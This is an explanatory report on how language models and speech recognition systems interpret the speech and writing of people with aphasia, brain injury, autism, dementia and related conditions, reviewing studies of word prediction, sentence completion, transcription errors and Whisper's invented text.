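# How language models handle discourse from people with cognitive and communication disabilities

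## Which conditions change how people converse, and what does a language model do with their words?

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use them to answer what people type or say. Many people who use these chatbots, or could, have a condition that changes how they speak and write. After a stroke, a person may produce only a few words at a time, some of them wrong. Someone with a head injury may talk at length and lose the point. Researchers have only begun to study how well language models handle such language. Most of the direct studies are small, and many tested models that their makers have since replaced.

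People with cognitive and communication disabilities often manage single words well but have trouble using them in discourse. *Practical Machine Learning for Aphasic Discourse Analysis* (Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues, 2025) defines discourse as language in connected, meaningful units such as narratives, explanations and conversations. People with mild aphasia, for example, may find words and build sentences fairly well but still struggle to organize their ideas or keep a story coherent.

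### The conditions and their effects on discourse

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage that can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. Stroke is the leading cause. In the acute phase, 20 to 40% of strokes cause aphasia, according to *Improving Care for People With Aphasia*, an article on training healthcare staff. Clinicians often classify aphasia as non-fluent or fluent. In non-fluent aphasia, speech is halting and short, sometimes little more than a string of nouns. In fluent aphasia, sentences flow at a normal pace but may contain wrong or invented words and carry little information. Anomia, or trouble finding the intended word, is common in every type, as Hinckley and Jayes (2023) note in *Person-centered care for people with aphasia*. Most people with aphasia also have some difficulty understanding speech.

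Pittman and colleagues give a sample utterance from a picture description, "uh bog uh dog chased a xxx up a tree", where "xxx" marks a word the transcriber could not make out. "Bog" looks like a paraphasia, an unintended word or sound in place of the intended one, which the speaker then corrected. Speech therapists measure how informative such speech is by counting the words that are accurate, relevant and informative about the topic. The coders dropped the fillers and the unclear word, then credited five of the remaining seven words. Anyone looking at the picture, which shows a cat's rescue, could probably supply the missing word, but a reader with only the transcript must guess.

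Aphasia does not in itself reduce intelligence. Many people with aphasia keep their cognitive and social abilities, which healthcare staff frequently overlook. But the same brain damage can also impair memory or attention, so Hinckley and Jayes warn against broad assumptions in either direction. Practitioners take decisions away from patients whose abilities they underestimate, and withhold the help patients need to decide well when they overestimate those abilities.

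Brain injury can also disrupt conversation while leaving vocabulary and grammar largely intact. Cognitive-communication disorder is trouble communicating caused by impaired attention, memory, planning or social cognition (the ability to read other people's feelings and intentions). About two-thirds of people with an acquired brain injury have it, according to *Lived experience of cognitive-communication changes for people with acquired brain injury* (Behn, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). They may talk far too much or hardly at all, go off on tangents, or perseverate, which means returning to a word or topic after the conversation has moved on. Disinhibition leads some to say things they would once have kept to themselves.

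Behn and colleagues reviewed 13 qualitative studies in which 103 people with brain injury and 66 relatives, friends and carers described the disorder. The people with brain injury described losing words, forgetting what they were about to say and falling behind when talk moved quickly. One could manage a greeting but then had no idea how to go on. Fatigue made these problems worse, and family members planned serious conversations around it, allowing for rest periods and turning off the television. Lack of awareness was another recurring theme. One participant told a speech pathologist that the sessions were a waste of his time, then failed every test. Some people found written and online exchanges as overwhelming as speech, while others wrote online with ease because they could think before answering. The second group's experience is relevant to chatbots, which wait as long as a person takes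 to type. Nine of the 13 studies came from Australia, and four did not state how they established that participants had the disorder. The reviewers nonetheless had high confidence in seven of their eight themes.

Autism is a developmental condition, and autistic adults vary widely in their language abilities. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in two groups researchers had followed since childhood, 35% and 46% of the adults took the version of a standard assessment meant for people who do not speak in phrases. Other autistic adults match or outperform non-autistic people on vocabulary tests. They tend to have trouble with language whose meaning depends on context, such as idioms, hints and metaphors, and many prefer to take words literally. Many also speak more directly than their listeners expect. Autistic adults who speak little or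 not at all may use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), tools ranging from picture boards to speech-generating devices.

Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) mostly affects how a person manages conversation. Someone with ADHD may interrupt, digress, skip a step that seemed obvious or write a long message in the order the thoughts arrived. The term *neurodivergent* describes people whose neurological make-up differs from the majority's, including people with ADHD, autism or dyslexia; people in the majority are called *neurotypical*. Dementia is a progressive decline in memory and thinking. The first signs are often trouble finding words, vague words such as "thing" and repeated questions. In one form, primary progressive aphasia, a degenerative disease directly damages language abilities. Intellectual disability begins in childhood and limits reasoning, learning and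 everyday skills. Some people with it speak in short, concrete sentences and find abstract or many-part questions hard, and some answer "yes" to questions they have not understood.

Conditions also overlap, and their effects change with tiredness, treatment and time, so a diagnosis is a poor guide to what a particular person's next message will look like.

### What a good conversation partner does

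People who live with someone with a cognitive-communication disorder learn to help them converse. In the studies that Behn and colleagues reviewed, these people summarized the conversation, supplied key words, asked what the person meant, steered attention back to the topic and gave reminders. They also struggled to decide when to step in. One wife did not want to tell her partner what to say, but could hear that her partner was making no sense and had not noticed. Helping wore many of them down, and some said they could never relax in company.

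For aphasia there is a trained version of this help. Aura Kagan and colleagues at the Aphasia Institute in Toronto developed Supported Conversation for Adults with Aphasia, in which it is the partner who learns new skills. Kagan's premise, as *Creating opportunities to communicate and connect in a global pandemic* summarizes it, is that a conversation's success depends on the skill and experience of both people and on the resources they have to hand. The partner first acknowledges competence, making clear by word and manner that the person with aphasia remains a capable adult. The partner then helps to reveal that competence, and Hinckley and Jayes list the techniques for doing so:

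- Getting the message in: talk naturally but in short, simple sentences, gesture, and write down the key words.
- Getting the message out: allow time, ask yes/no or fixed-choice questions, and encourage the person to point, draw or write.
- Verifying: say back what you have understood, fill out incomplete messages and ask if you have them right. If accuracy matters, check in two different ways.

Kagan, Black and colleagues (2001), in *Training Volunteers as Conversation Partners Using "Supported Conversation for Adults With Aphasia"*, tested supported conversation in a controlled trial. Twenty volunteers received the training, and another twenty only spent time with people with aphasia. Raters scored the trained volunteers much higher on revealing their partners' competence and clearly higher on acknowledging it. The people with aphasia received no training, yet those who talked with trained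 volunteers were rated higher for exchanging messages and, by a smaller margin, for social skill. The trial was small and its outcomes were ratings of conversations, but it gives good reason to think that how able a person with aphasia appears depends partly on their conversation partner. Carers of people with dementia have since tried the approach in a pilot study, *Exploring supported conversation with familial caregivers of persons with dementia*.

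These techniques are a standard for assessing chatbots. Software can easily do some of them, such as writing short sentences and waiting indefinitely for a reply. Verification is harder, because the conversation partner must first suspect that something is unclear.

### Where the fault lies

Kagan's trial bears on an older dispute about why two people fail to understand each other. The deficit view attributes the failure to the person with the condition. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave the best-known statement of this view for autism in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*. They used a puppet play to test whether autistic children could attribute beliefs to other people, and argued that these children lack this ability, known as a "theory of mind". The view still shapes the diagnostic criteria, which include persistent impairments in social communication.

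Disabled activists had already attacked the general form of this idea. In 1974 Hunt, Finkelstein, Davis and others founded the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation in Britain, and its members argued that disability was a form of social oppression (Barnes, 2019, *Understanding the Social Model of Disability*). The "social model" that grew from their work separates impairment, a feature of someone's body or mind, from disability, the disadvantage society attaches to the impairment.

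The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012) that when people with very different outlooks try to communicate, each misreads the other. He called this the "double empathy problem." In his account, people build social meaning together as they interact, so there is no fixed set of rules for one side to fail at. Non-autistic people often guess wildly wrong about autistic minds, but they can blame a breakdown on the other person's condition and think no more about it. Autistic people meet such breakdowns daily and have to learn the majority's ways to get by. Milton grants that autistic people often lack insight into how non-autistic people see things, but he argues that non-autistic people lack insight into autistic people too.

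De Marchena and colleagues report that autistic people often consider it polite to ask questions that confirm a shared understanding, while non-autistic listeners may hear the same questions as rude or as a challenge to authority.

Experiments give mixed support to Milton's account. In 2020 Crompton and colleagues had 72 people pass a story along in chains, as in the game of telephone. Chains of autistic people kept as much of it as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more, as Milton's account predicts. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the experiment with 311 people at three universities. It again found no overall difference between autistic and non-autistic chains, although the autistic chains lost the details of a fictional story somewhat faster. This time the mixed chains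 did no worse than the others. Retelling a passage is more one-sided than real conversation, and the participants all spoke and had high average IQs, so difficulties may still arise in other settings or groups. The result counts against both the idea that autistic people are simply poor at conveying information and any simple rule that a mismatch between speakers garbles the message.

Other psychologists object to the theory itself. Livingston and colleagues (2024) argue in *The double empathy problem* that researchers have defined the concept poorly and confused it with other concepts, and they advise against applying it in practice until that changes. Bollen and van Grunsven responded with *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis*.

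Applying Milton's idea to software requires even more caution, because he was writing about two people who each have a social world, and a chatbot is not a person with a lifetime of misunderstandings. But whoever builds a chatbot still decides what normal conversation looks like, and that decision may disadvantage users who talk differently. Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, interviewed and surveyed 16 people in the United States who build human-like chatbots, robots and similar systems. Nearly all had overlooked what users and other developers might conclude from their work about the proper way to communicate. Rizvi and colleagues use the term *neuronormativity* for treating neurotypical social behavior as the norm.

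### From message to reply

A typed message reaches the model as text, but speech recognition software usually has to convert a spoken one into text first. The system must also judge when the speaker has finished, which is called endpointing. If either step goes wrong, the model receives the result as if it were what the person said. Some newer systems feed the sound directly to the model instead.

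The application then adds the message to the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The application shows the reply on a screen or reads it aloud.

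A language model that works from a transcript misses much of what a human partner relies on. For instance, speaking autistic adults depend heavily on hand gestures to manage turns in conversation, according to de Marchena and colleagues. The transcript omits these gestures, along with frowns, drawings and pointing.

How the model continues the text depends on its training, which usually has three stages:

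- In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions to make the correct token more likely. The model acquires grammar, facts and habits of style from whatever that text contains.
- In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests paired with suitable answers. It learns to respond to a request, where a model fresh from pretraining might simply add more requests of the same kind.
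- In preference training, they tune it toward answers that raters, or a model of raters, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model, a second model trained on such judgments, to score the answers.

### Three places where it can go wrong

The model may misread the user. A paraphasia can turn a sentence into a different but sensible one, as when someone who wants a spoon asks for a fork. The question may be buried in the middle of a long message. Fluent text can also mislead. Behn and colleagues point out that people whose surface language is intact after a brain injury can pass for competent communicators, and a reader who notices nothing odd has no reason to check further.

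The model may also fail to check its understanding. Conversation partners establish that they understand each other by, for example, asking for clarification or acknowledging what they heard, which linguists call grounding. The review *What is Functional Communication?* describes how grounding takes longer in aphasia and more often needs both partners. Agreement alone is weak evidence of understanding. Hinckley and Jayes imagine a stroke patient, Terry, who says "Okay, okay" to the neurologist, the nurse and each of the therapists, and leaves them arguing over whether Terry has understood anything. A chatbot that asks "Is that right?" and receives "ok" can't tell whether the user has understood either.

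Finally, the model may interpret a message correctly but reply in a form that the person cannot use. For readers with aphasia, Hinckley and Jayes recommend short declarative sentences, common words, nouns in place of ambiguous pronouns, large print and plenty of white space. Six dense paragraphs do not meet these recommendations, even if they are accurate. But no single format suits everyone. An autistic reader who takes words literally may want every condition and exception spelled out, and that much detail would overwhelm someone with aphasia.

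A person who cannot get through a long reply may never discover that it answers the wrong question, and someone who doesn't realize they were unclear has no reason to suspect they were misunderstood. In the families that Behn and colleagues describe, a wife or friend often catches the mistake. Someone using a chatbot alone doesn't have that help unless the chatbot checks for misunderstandings itself.

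## Can a language model work out what a person with aphasia means?

Suppose someone asks a man with aphasia how he got to his appointment, and he answers, "Mother drive hospital and then the, the ..." The example is invented, but its gaps are typical. Grammar and the question are enough to fill in most of the missing words and get "My mother drove me to the hospital." The last phrase is harder to complete because it stops before the noun, which could have been the doctor, the scan or the long wait. "Mother" may also be a paraphasia, a wrong word produced in place of the intended one. If he meant his wife, the answer contains no sign of the error, because it makes sense with either person.

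Fragments without any wrong words can be ambiguous too. Van Vaals, Matusevych and Tsiwah (2024) give the example "He book table" in *Generating Completions for Fragmented Broca's Aphasic Sentences Using Large Language Models*. They suggest it could mean that he put the book on the table, took it from the table or wants it there. It could also mean that he booked a table, a reading they don't list. Someone in the room might see a book or know about the dinner plans, but a language model has only the words and whatever came earlier in the conversation.

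Most tests of this ability use AphasiaBank, a shared database of recorded interviews and language tasks with people who have aphasia. Human transcribers typed up the recordings, so the models worked from cleaner text than they would get from speech recognition software, which sometimes adds words the speaker never said.

### Guessing the intended word

In 2023 Alexandra Salem and colleagues trained a language model called BigBird to predict the word a speaker had intended when they produced a paraphasia instead. In 50.7% of cases, its first guess matched the word that human readers had identified, and in 70% its first five guesses included that word, according to *Evaluating the utility of large language models*. BigBird had trouble with nonwords. *Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia* (Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is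 because a listener may notice that "busher" sounds like "butter", while a model trained on text gets only an unfamiliar spelling. A later model, BORT, takes phonetic symbols as well as ordinary spelling.

Also in 2023, Purohit and colleagues tested ChatGPT on circumlocution, in which a speaker talks around a word they can't recall. The test had only 12 sentences, and ChatGPT named the intended word in 11 of them (91.6%).

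*Intended Target Identification for Anomia Patients with Gradient-based Selective Augmentation* (Kim, Storaï and Hwang, 2024) presents a specialized retriever for people with anomia. The retriever converts the speaker's words and each candidate answer into lists of numbers, then ranks the candidates by how closely they match the speaker's words. Kim and colleagues describe two obstacles. The speaker may leave out the most useful words, as when someone trying to say "Godmother" never mentions a fairy. The speaker may also use misleading words, such as "queen".

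The researchers train the retriever to handle misleading words by adding more noise. They measure how strongly each word in a training example affects the retriever's answer. The few words with the greatest effect are usually reliable clues, so the researchers leave those alone. They delete or replace some of the words ranked just below them and train the retriever to find the right answer anyway, which makes it less dependent on any one doubtful word. To make up for missing words, they look for examples where the retriever ranked the right answer too low. They treat the candidates it ranked highest as additional correct answers, assuming these share vocabulary with the real one, and train a second copy of the retriever on the enlarged set. The final system combines both copies.

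Kim and colleagues first tried the idea on posts by people struggling to recall a film's title. The writers were not a group with aphasia, so the results apply to aphasia only by analogy. When the researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the posts, the search improved in 40.1% of cases and got worse in the rest.

Kim and colleagues then used A-Cinderella, a test set that Salem's group had made from AphasiaBank recordings of people retelling the fairy tale. Each item hides a word the speaker got wrong, and the model has to supply the intended one. In about 26% of items the speaker was repeating or correcting part of the phrase, so the answer could appear right beside the gap. Kim's group removed these clues to make a harder version. The table compares the version of their retriever trained with deleted words with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

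| System | First guess correct | Correct word in first five | First guess, giveaways removed | First five, giveaways removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever from Kim and colleagues | 43.0% | 65.0% | 32.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.0% | 49.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% |

In the harder version, with the giveaways removed, the retriever's lead on first guesses nearly disappeared. Both systems' first guesses were wrong about two times in three, even though the plot of Cinderella is well known. The retriever had also trained on other retellings of the same story, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a specialized system would beat a general one in ordinary conversation. The retriever did much better with five guesses than with one, which is a reason to show the speaker a short list of options, as supported conversation already does with fixed-choice questions.

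### Completing broken sentences

People with Broca's aphasia understand much of what they hear but speak in short, effortful fragments, often without articles, prepositions or verb endings. To train a model to complete these fragments, researchers need thousands of them, each paired with the full sentence the speaker intended. No such collection exists, so van Vaals and colleagues made an artificial one.

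The researchers used a rule-based program to damage sentences of up to 15 words from a corpus of everyday American conversation. The program deleted each article, preposition or particle with a probability of 70%, and each verb, adjective or adverb with a probability of 50%. It also switched some nouns between singular and plural and swapped some pronouns. For example, "That band had sung that very night" became "Band have very night." The researchers then trained four models to restore the original sentences. The models came from Google's T5 and FLAN-T5 families, which date from 2019 to 2022. They had between 220 million and 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

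On damaged sentences that the models had not seen in training, their completions scored 0.87 or 0.88 for cosine similarity. This measure uses another model to represent the meanings of two sentences as numbers and compares them, with a maximum score of 1. The wording matched less well, with the best model scoring about 57 out of 100 on a measure of shared character sequences.

These scores come from artificial fragments, which differ noticeably from real ones. Van Vaals and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell real aphasic sentences from their artificial ones, and it was right 83% of the time. The same kind of classifier was right 80% of the time at telling real aphasic sentences from those of neurotypical speakers. By this measure, the artificial sentences were at least as easy to tell from real aphasic ones as neurotypical sentences were.

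The researchers also gave two of the models real utterances from AphasiaBank. Nobody knew what the speakers had intended to say, so the researchers could only judge whether the completions seemed reasonable. Some did, such as "Because there is a kid in here" for "Because kid in here". Longer fragments generally led to better completions than one or two words. But the models left many errors uncorrected, and sometimes they reversed the meaning. One turned "And he is" into "And he is not", and the other did the same to "And peanut butter is". Given "I have lost my", one model added "mind", which completes a common phrase, but the speaker may have lost something else.

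### Rewriting whole answers

In a conversation, a question narrows down what the answer could mean. Adikari and colleagues used this when they tested GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024. The test used 1,982 utterances by 180 people with aphasia, taken from interviews about their strokes and recovery. The prompt gave GPT-4o five corrected examples of each kind of error and the last six utterances of the interview.

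GPT-4o's rewritten utterances were on average 80.0% similar to versions corrected by AphasiaBank's human coders, against 77.5% for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4o scored highest, at 88.8%, for conduction aphasia, in which people speak fairly fluently but make many sound errors. It scored lowest, at 74.7%, for global aphasia, the most severe type. Two speech pathologists rated how well 40 of the outputs preserved the intended meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5. Their average scores were 4.17 and 3.90, though they agreed only modestly on individual outputs.

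GPT-4o had an important advantage over a chatbot in ordinary use because its input showed where the errors were. The coders had already found the wrong words, and the researchers had replaced them with a placeholder. In the invented example above, a chatbot would receive "mother" instead of a placeholder, with nothing to mark the word as wrong.

Similarity scores also overstate the model's accuracy, because the rewritten sentence and the reference share all the words that the speaker got right. In one interview, coders understood the speaker to mean reading a paragraph and then making a sentence. GPT-4o wrote that the person was reading books and making notes, a different activity, and still scored 0.76. Adikari and colleagues warn that sentences with opposite meanings can score as close matches. In their list of possible misinterpretations, "I don't feel good" becomes "I feel good" with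 a similarity of 0.88. The exact figures in that list look illustrative, since one output identical to its reference gets 0.92 when it should get 1, but such errors are still a real danger, particularly when the listener is a nurse.

*R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication* (Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built for people with aphasia to try. Speech recognition turns the user's speech into text, and a language model rewrites the text in light of the other person's question. In the full design, the user then chooses or edits a version, and the app reads it aloud.

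To choose the language model, the team selected 30 question-and-answer pairs from AphasiaBank involving speakers with mild to moderate aphasia. They ran the pairs through eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Five team members with clinical or technical expertise then picked the best interpretation of each answer. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, received 40.4% of the votes, followed by Qwen 2.5 with 25% and Gemma 2 with 15.4%. After the judges met to reconcile their scores, Mixtral had 36.7% of the consensus votes. The judges picked the best interpretation available, so the votes don't measure how often even the best one was right.

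In September 2024, three people with moderate aphasia and one with mild aphasia tried the prototype. They answered eight prepared questions about booking a holiday, with a researcher's help. Their average score on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire, was 75 out of 100, with individual scores from 62.5 to 85. The team counts anything above 70 as acceptable. The questionnaire measures how easy and pleasant a system is to use more than how accurate it is. In the interviews and a separate focus group of six clinicians, participants found the output sometimes accurate and sometimes poor, and they wanted it to be faster. Al-Tamimi and colleagues also found that Mixtral was sometimes wrong and often wordy.

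To speed up the app, the team tested 12 smaller models with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Each interpreted 30 samples of dialogue ten times, which produced 3,600 responses. Another language model, Qwen3 8B, scored them from 0 to 1 on relevance to the question, faithfulness to what the speaker said, and completeness. Qwen 2.5 3B had the highest average of the 12, at 0.814, close to Mixtral's 0.838, and took 0.6 seconds per response compared with Mixtral's 2.4 seconds. Qwen3 8B may have scored Qwen 2.5 3B higher because they belong to the same model family.

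The team reports marked hallucination, meaning content with no basis in what the speaker said, in models below 1.5 billion parameters. The scores clearly support this for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which got 0.566 for faithfulness. But they don't show a sharp cut-off by size, since Gemma 3 1B scored 0.806, higher than the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 at 0.761.

The study's models were old by the time it appeared in October 2026. Mixtral dates from December 2023 and Qwen 2.5 from September 2024. The team had also chosen models that could run locally, for privacy and speed. The results are a fair guide to what a phone app of that period could do, but not a good one to what the best current models can do.

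### Where the answer key came from

The R-SPEAK team had no record of what the 30 speakers had meant, so their reference was the interpretations their judges had picked, which language models had written. *Enhancing Aphasia Speech Interpretation using Small Language Models (SLMs)*, a June 2025 companion paper by Al-Tamimi, Radford and colleagues, gives an example. An interviewer asked someone whether they remembered much about their strokes. The person began "well the first one. no." and then described hearing the doctors talk that morning, being unable to do things and later having no words.

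In the reference interpretation, written by a model called WizardLM2, the speaker hears the doctors "as they discussed my condition". The speaker had said only that the doctors were talking and could be heard. The interpretation also refers to a single stroke, but the opening words may have meant that the speaker did not remember the first stroke and was now describing another.

In the companion study, small models scored higher the more closely they matched such references. The best attempt at this answer scored 0.82. It covered the hearing and the loss of words, but moved the overheard talk to the moment of the strokes. The worst scored 0.45. It left out the loss of words and placed the scene in a hospital room, which the speaker had not mentioned. So the score was higher for the fuller account, but it did not drop for an error that was also in the reference, and a model that stayed closer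 to the speaker's words might even have lost points.

In the same study, instructions helped somewhat. One prompt had the models pick out the meaningful words, infer what the person was trying to communicate, relate it to the question and then write an interpretation. The median similarity was 0.68 with this prompt and 0.64 when the models received only the task.

### Telling information from error

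A model interpreting aphasic speech has to judge which words to rely on. Speech therapists make a similar judgment when they count a speaker's informative words, which they call correct information units. Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, tested whether four open-weight models could do this scoring. They used 16 descriptions of the cat rescue picture, which also prompted "uh bog uh dog chased a xxx up a tree". The speakers had no, mild, moderate or severe aphasia. Two trained raters had labeled all 1,893 words, and their counts agreed almost perfectly.

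The models did badly when they received only the definition and a description of the picture, an approach known as zero-shot prompting. The three usable models found between 25% and 51% of the words that the raters considered informative, a measure called recall. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, was too erratic to assess. After the researchers added examples of scored transcripts to the prompt, the three models' recall rose to between 71% and 96%. But their precision, the share of the words they marked that the raters also considered informative, was only 70 to 75%.

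Pittman and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.78 to 0.82 for the three models when given a fixed set of examples. Nearly two-thirds of the words were informative, so a program that marked every word as informative would score about 0.77 to 0.79. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was between 0.19 and 0.27 for the models given examples, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The examples changed the models' behavior but did not make them reliable at identifying informative words.

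The models did best on speakers with mild aphasia and worst on those with moderate aphasia, whose errors they often counted as information. According to the study's abstract, performance was weakest in more severe aphasia, but the severe group contributed only 11 words, far too few to support any conclusion. Pittman and colleagues suggest that moderate aphasia is hard because the speech has enough meaning to seem informative but also contains distortions and unfinished statements. They also point out that a clinician usually knows the speaker and learns to recognize recurring errors. A model processing a person's speech for the first time lacks that experience.

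Models can also mistake ordinary speech for impaired speech. *CogBench* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eight open-weight models that process audio and text could screen for Alzheimer's disease. Screening for Alzheimer's is different from interpreting what a person with aphasia means, but both involve judging what an irregularity in speech means. The best model was right about 66% of the time on English recordings, in which about half the speakers had the disease.

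One speaker with a perfect score on a standard cognitive test described a picture clearly and in order, then trailed off with "and the child is..." The models took this harmless hesitation as a sign of impairment. They made the opposite mistake with a 75-year-old man who had Alzheimer's disease, repeatedly classifying him as healthy because his speech was fluent and grammatical, although his description was brief, repetitive and short on content. In both cases the models gave more weight to fluency than to content. A chatbot with the same tendency could question a healthy speaker's pause and accept a fluent paraphasia without comment.

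### Checking with the speaker

Whenever a model fills the gaps in what a person with aphasia said, the result no longer looks uncertain. A listener can tell that something is missing from "He book table", but if the model turns it into "He put the book on the table", the listener may act on it without realizing that some of the words were guessed. Allen, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing AI for aphasia*, report that one adult with aphasia wrote more sentences with fewer errors when using ChatGPT as an editor. This is useful for the writer, but counts of sentences and errors can't show whether the text still says what the person meant.

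Outside experts can't settle what a speaker meant either. Al-Tamimi and colleagues say they could not confirm their reference interpretations because they didn't know the speakers and had the utterances without the surrounding conversation. Van Vaals and colleagues propose asking native English speakers to write target completions for real aphasic sentences. This would give researchers a shared set of reference answers, but the answers would record what other people supposed the speakers meant. The Cinderella and cat-rescue tasks partly avoid the problem because everyone knows the story or can see the picture. Ordinary conversation rarely has a known story or picture to check against, so the speaker's own confirmation is especially important.

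R-SPEAK's design includes that confirmation, since the user decides which version the app reads aloud. The stroke survivors and carer who helped plan it considered this essential. They wanted the app to display the corrected phrase, read it aloud to the user and provide a button for reporting mistakes. But checking a sentence requires some abilities that aphasia can impair. Three of the four people who tried the prototype reported difficulty reading, and one pointed out that some people can't read at all. A speech therapist in the focus group added that users must be able to monitor the output and judge whether it is right. Someone who doesn't notice a paraphasia when speaking may also miss it on the screen.

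A short spoken choice would be easier for the user than a polished paragraph. For "He book table", the app could ask whether he put the book down or picked it up, and offer "something else" as a third option. The tests described here scored models on supplying a missing word, a full sentence, an interpretation or a label. Models got no credit for recognizing that a fragment was ambiguous and asking about it, although that would often be the best response in conversation.

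There also appears to be no published test of 2026's strongest models on aphasic language. GPT-4o is the most capable model in these studies, and Pittman and colleagues leave larger models to future work. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) includes the recent Qwen3.5 family, but it compares the output of artificially impaired models with aphasic speech and does not test how well intact models understand such speech. Newer models may well make better use of clues in a conversation. For example, a good model might suspect the slip if the man who said "mother" had mentioned his wife's new car a minute earlier. Without such a clue, even a perfect reader of the transcript would have to ask him what he meant.

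## What goes wrong when the person speaks instead of typing?

In nearly all the tests of aphasic language described so far, human transcribers had turned the speech into text. When someone talks to a chatbot, software has to transcribe the speech and decide when the speaker has finished. Long pauses make both tasks harder. Typing often doesn't solve the problem, because aphasia affects writing as well as speech. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, point out that people with aphasia may have few alternatives when speech recognition fails.

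### Wrong and missing words

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They count the words the software substituted, dropped or added, and divide by the number of words the person said. If a transcript of a ten-word sentence has one wrong word, one missing word and one extra word, the error rate is 30%.

Mei and colleagues used six commercial speech recognition services to transcribe AphasiaBank interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it. All six had higher error rates on aphasic speech, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The most accurate, Rev AI, had an error rate of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the others. Microsoft's had the highest, at 17% and 9%. The gap remained when the researchers compared recordings matched for age, education, background noise and several other factors. The study appeared in 2026, but its transcripts date from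 October 2023, and some of the services have changed since.

Other studies report higher figures. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four systems by Kollapally and Akers, in which the best system had a median error rate of about 21% on aphasic speech. All four underrepresented verbs, which matters when a speaker already produces few of them. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier research that found error rates of 20 to 60%, averaging 38%.

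Part of this spread comes from the choice of recordings and part from the scoring. Mei and colleagues give the example "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". If one scorer expects every sound in the transcript and another accepts a version without the false starts, the same output gets two different error rates. The shorter version is probably better for a chatbot, but a speech therapist may need the false starts.

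Developers train most speech recognizers on typical speech, often with tidied transcripts. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022 and trained on 680,000 hours of audio, leaves out many fillers and repeated words. This is often harmless, but sometimes the software merges a filler with the next word. In *WhisperD*, Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) found that Whisper turned "uh distinct" into "staked" in a recording of a person with dementia. It transcribed "bureau" as "biro", "b-roll", "pure" and "do you roll?", and produced nothing when a speaker's voice was low. They also warn that a transcript that favors fluency can lose a speaker's corrections and changes of mind.

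Some people also have dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slurred or quiet. A stroke can cause dysarthria and aphasia together. Speech recognition has improved for people with dysarthria, but more slowly than for others. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest published error rates fell to a third of their 2008 level for dysarthric speech and to a fifth for other speech. The error rate for dysarthric speech relative to other speech therefore grew by about two-thirds.

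A shortage of recordings is one reason for the slower progress. The Speech Accessibility Project collects and transcribes English speech from people with speech disorders in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico, and shares it with developers. Its 2025 challenge scored teams on word error rate and on how well their transcripts preserved meaning. The organizers believe it was the first such contest to use a large collection and test systems on speakers who were not in the training data. Testing on new speakers matters because a system trained on one person's voice can work well for that person and still fail with a stranger.

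### Sentences nobody said

Besides replacing spoken words with wrong ones, Whisper adds whole sentences that have no basis in the recording. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 AphasiaBank segments, each about a sentence long, through the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered in spring 2023. About 40% of the segments came from people with aphasia and the rest from a comparison group.

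To find invented text, the researchers transcribed the same audio in April and again in May 2023, then looked for passages that differed between the two runs and made the transcript longer than the true one. One person said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added a mixing bowl and softened butter, and the second added an egg wash. The researchers then confirmed by hand that 187 segments, or 1.4%, contained invented text. This method would have missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

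At a rate of 1.4% per sentence, a person who spoke 50 sentences would have about an even chance of at least one invention if the errors occurred at random. But Koenecke and colleagues found more errors for people whose recordings contained a larger share of silence, which is common in aphasia. Segments from speakers with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, compared with 7.8 seconds and 16 words for the comparison group.

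The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. When one speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". It added relatives, illnesses or a website address to other transcripts, and it followed "Cinderella danced with the prince and..." with "Thank you for watching!" A doctor reading such a transcript might notice that something was wrong, but a chatbot receives the invented sentence as part of the user's message, with nothing to distinguish it from what the user said.

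Whisper can invent text during silences because of how it produces a transcript. Its encoder converts the sound into numbers, and its decoder, in effect a language model, predicts each token from the encoded sound and the text so far. When the speech is clear, the audio largely determines the next word. During a silence, the decoder has little to go on except which words usually follow, so it may continue with a plausible sentence. To leave the gap blank, it would have to stop, and its training included few examples of stopping.

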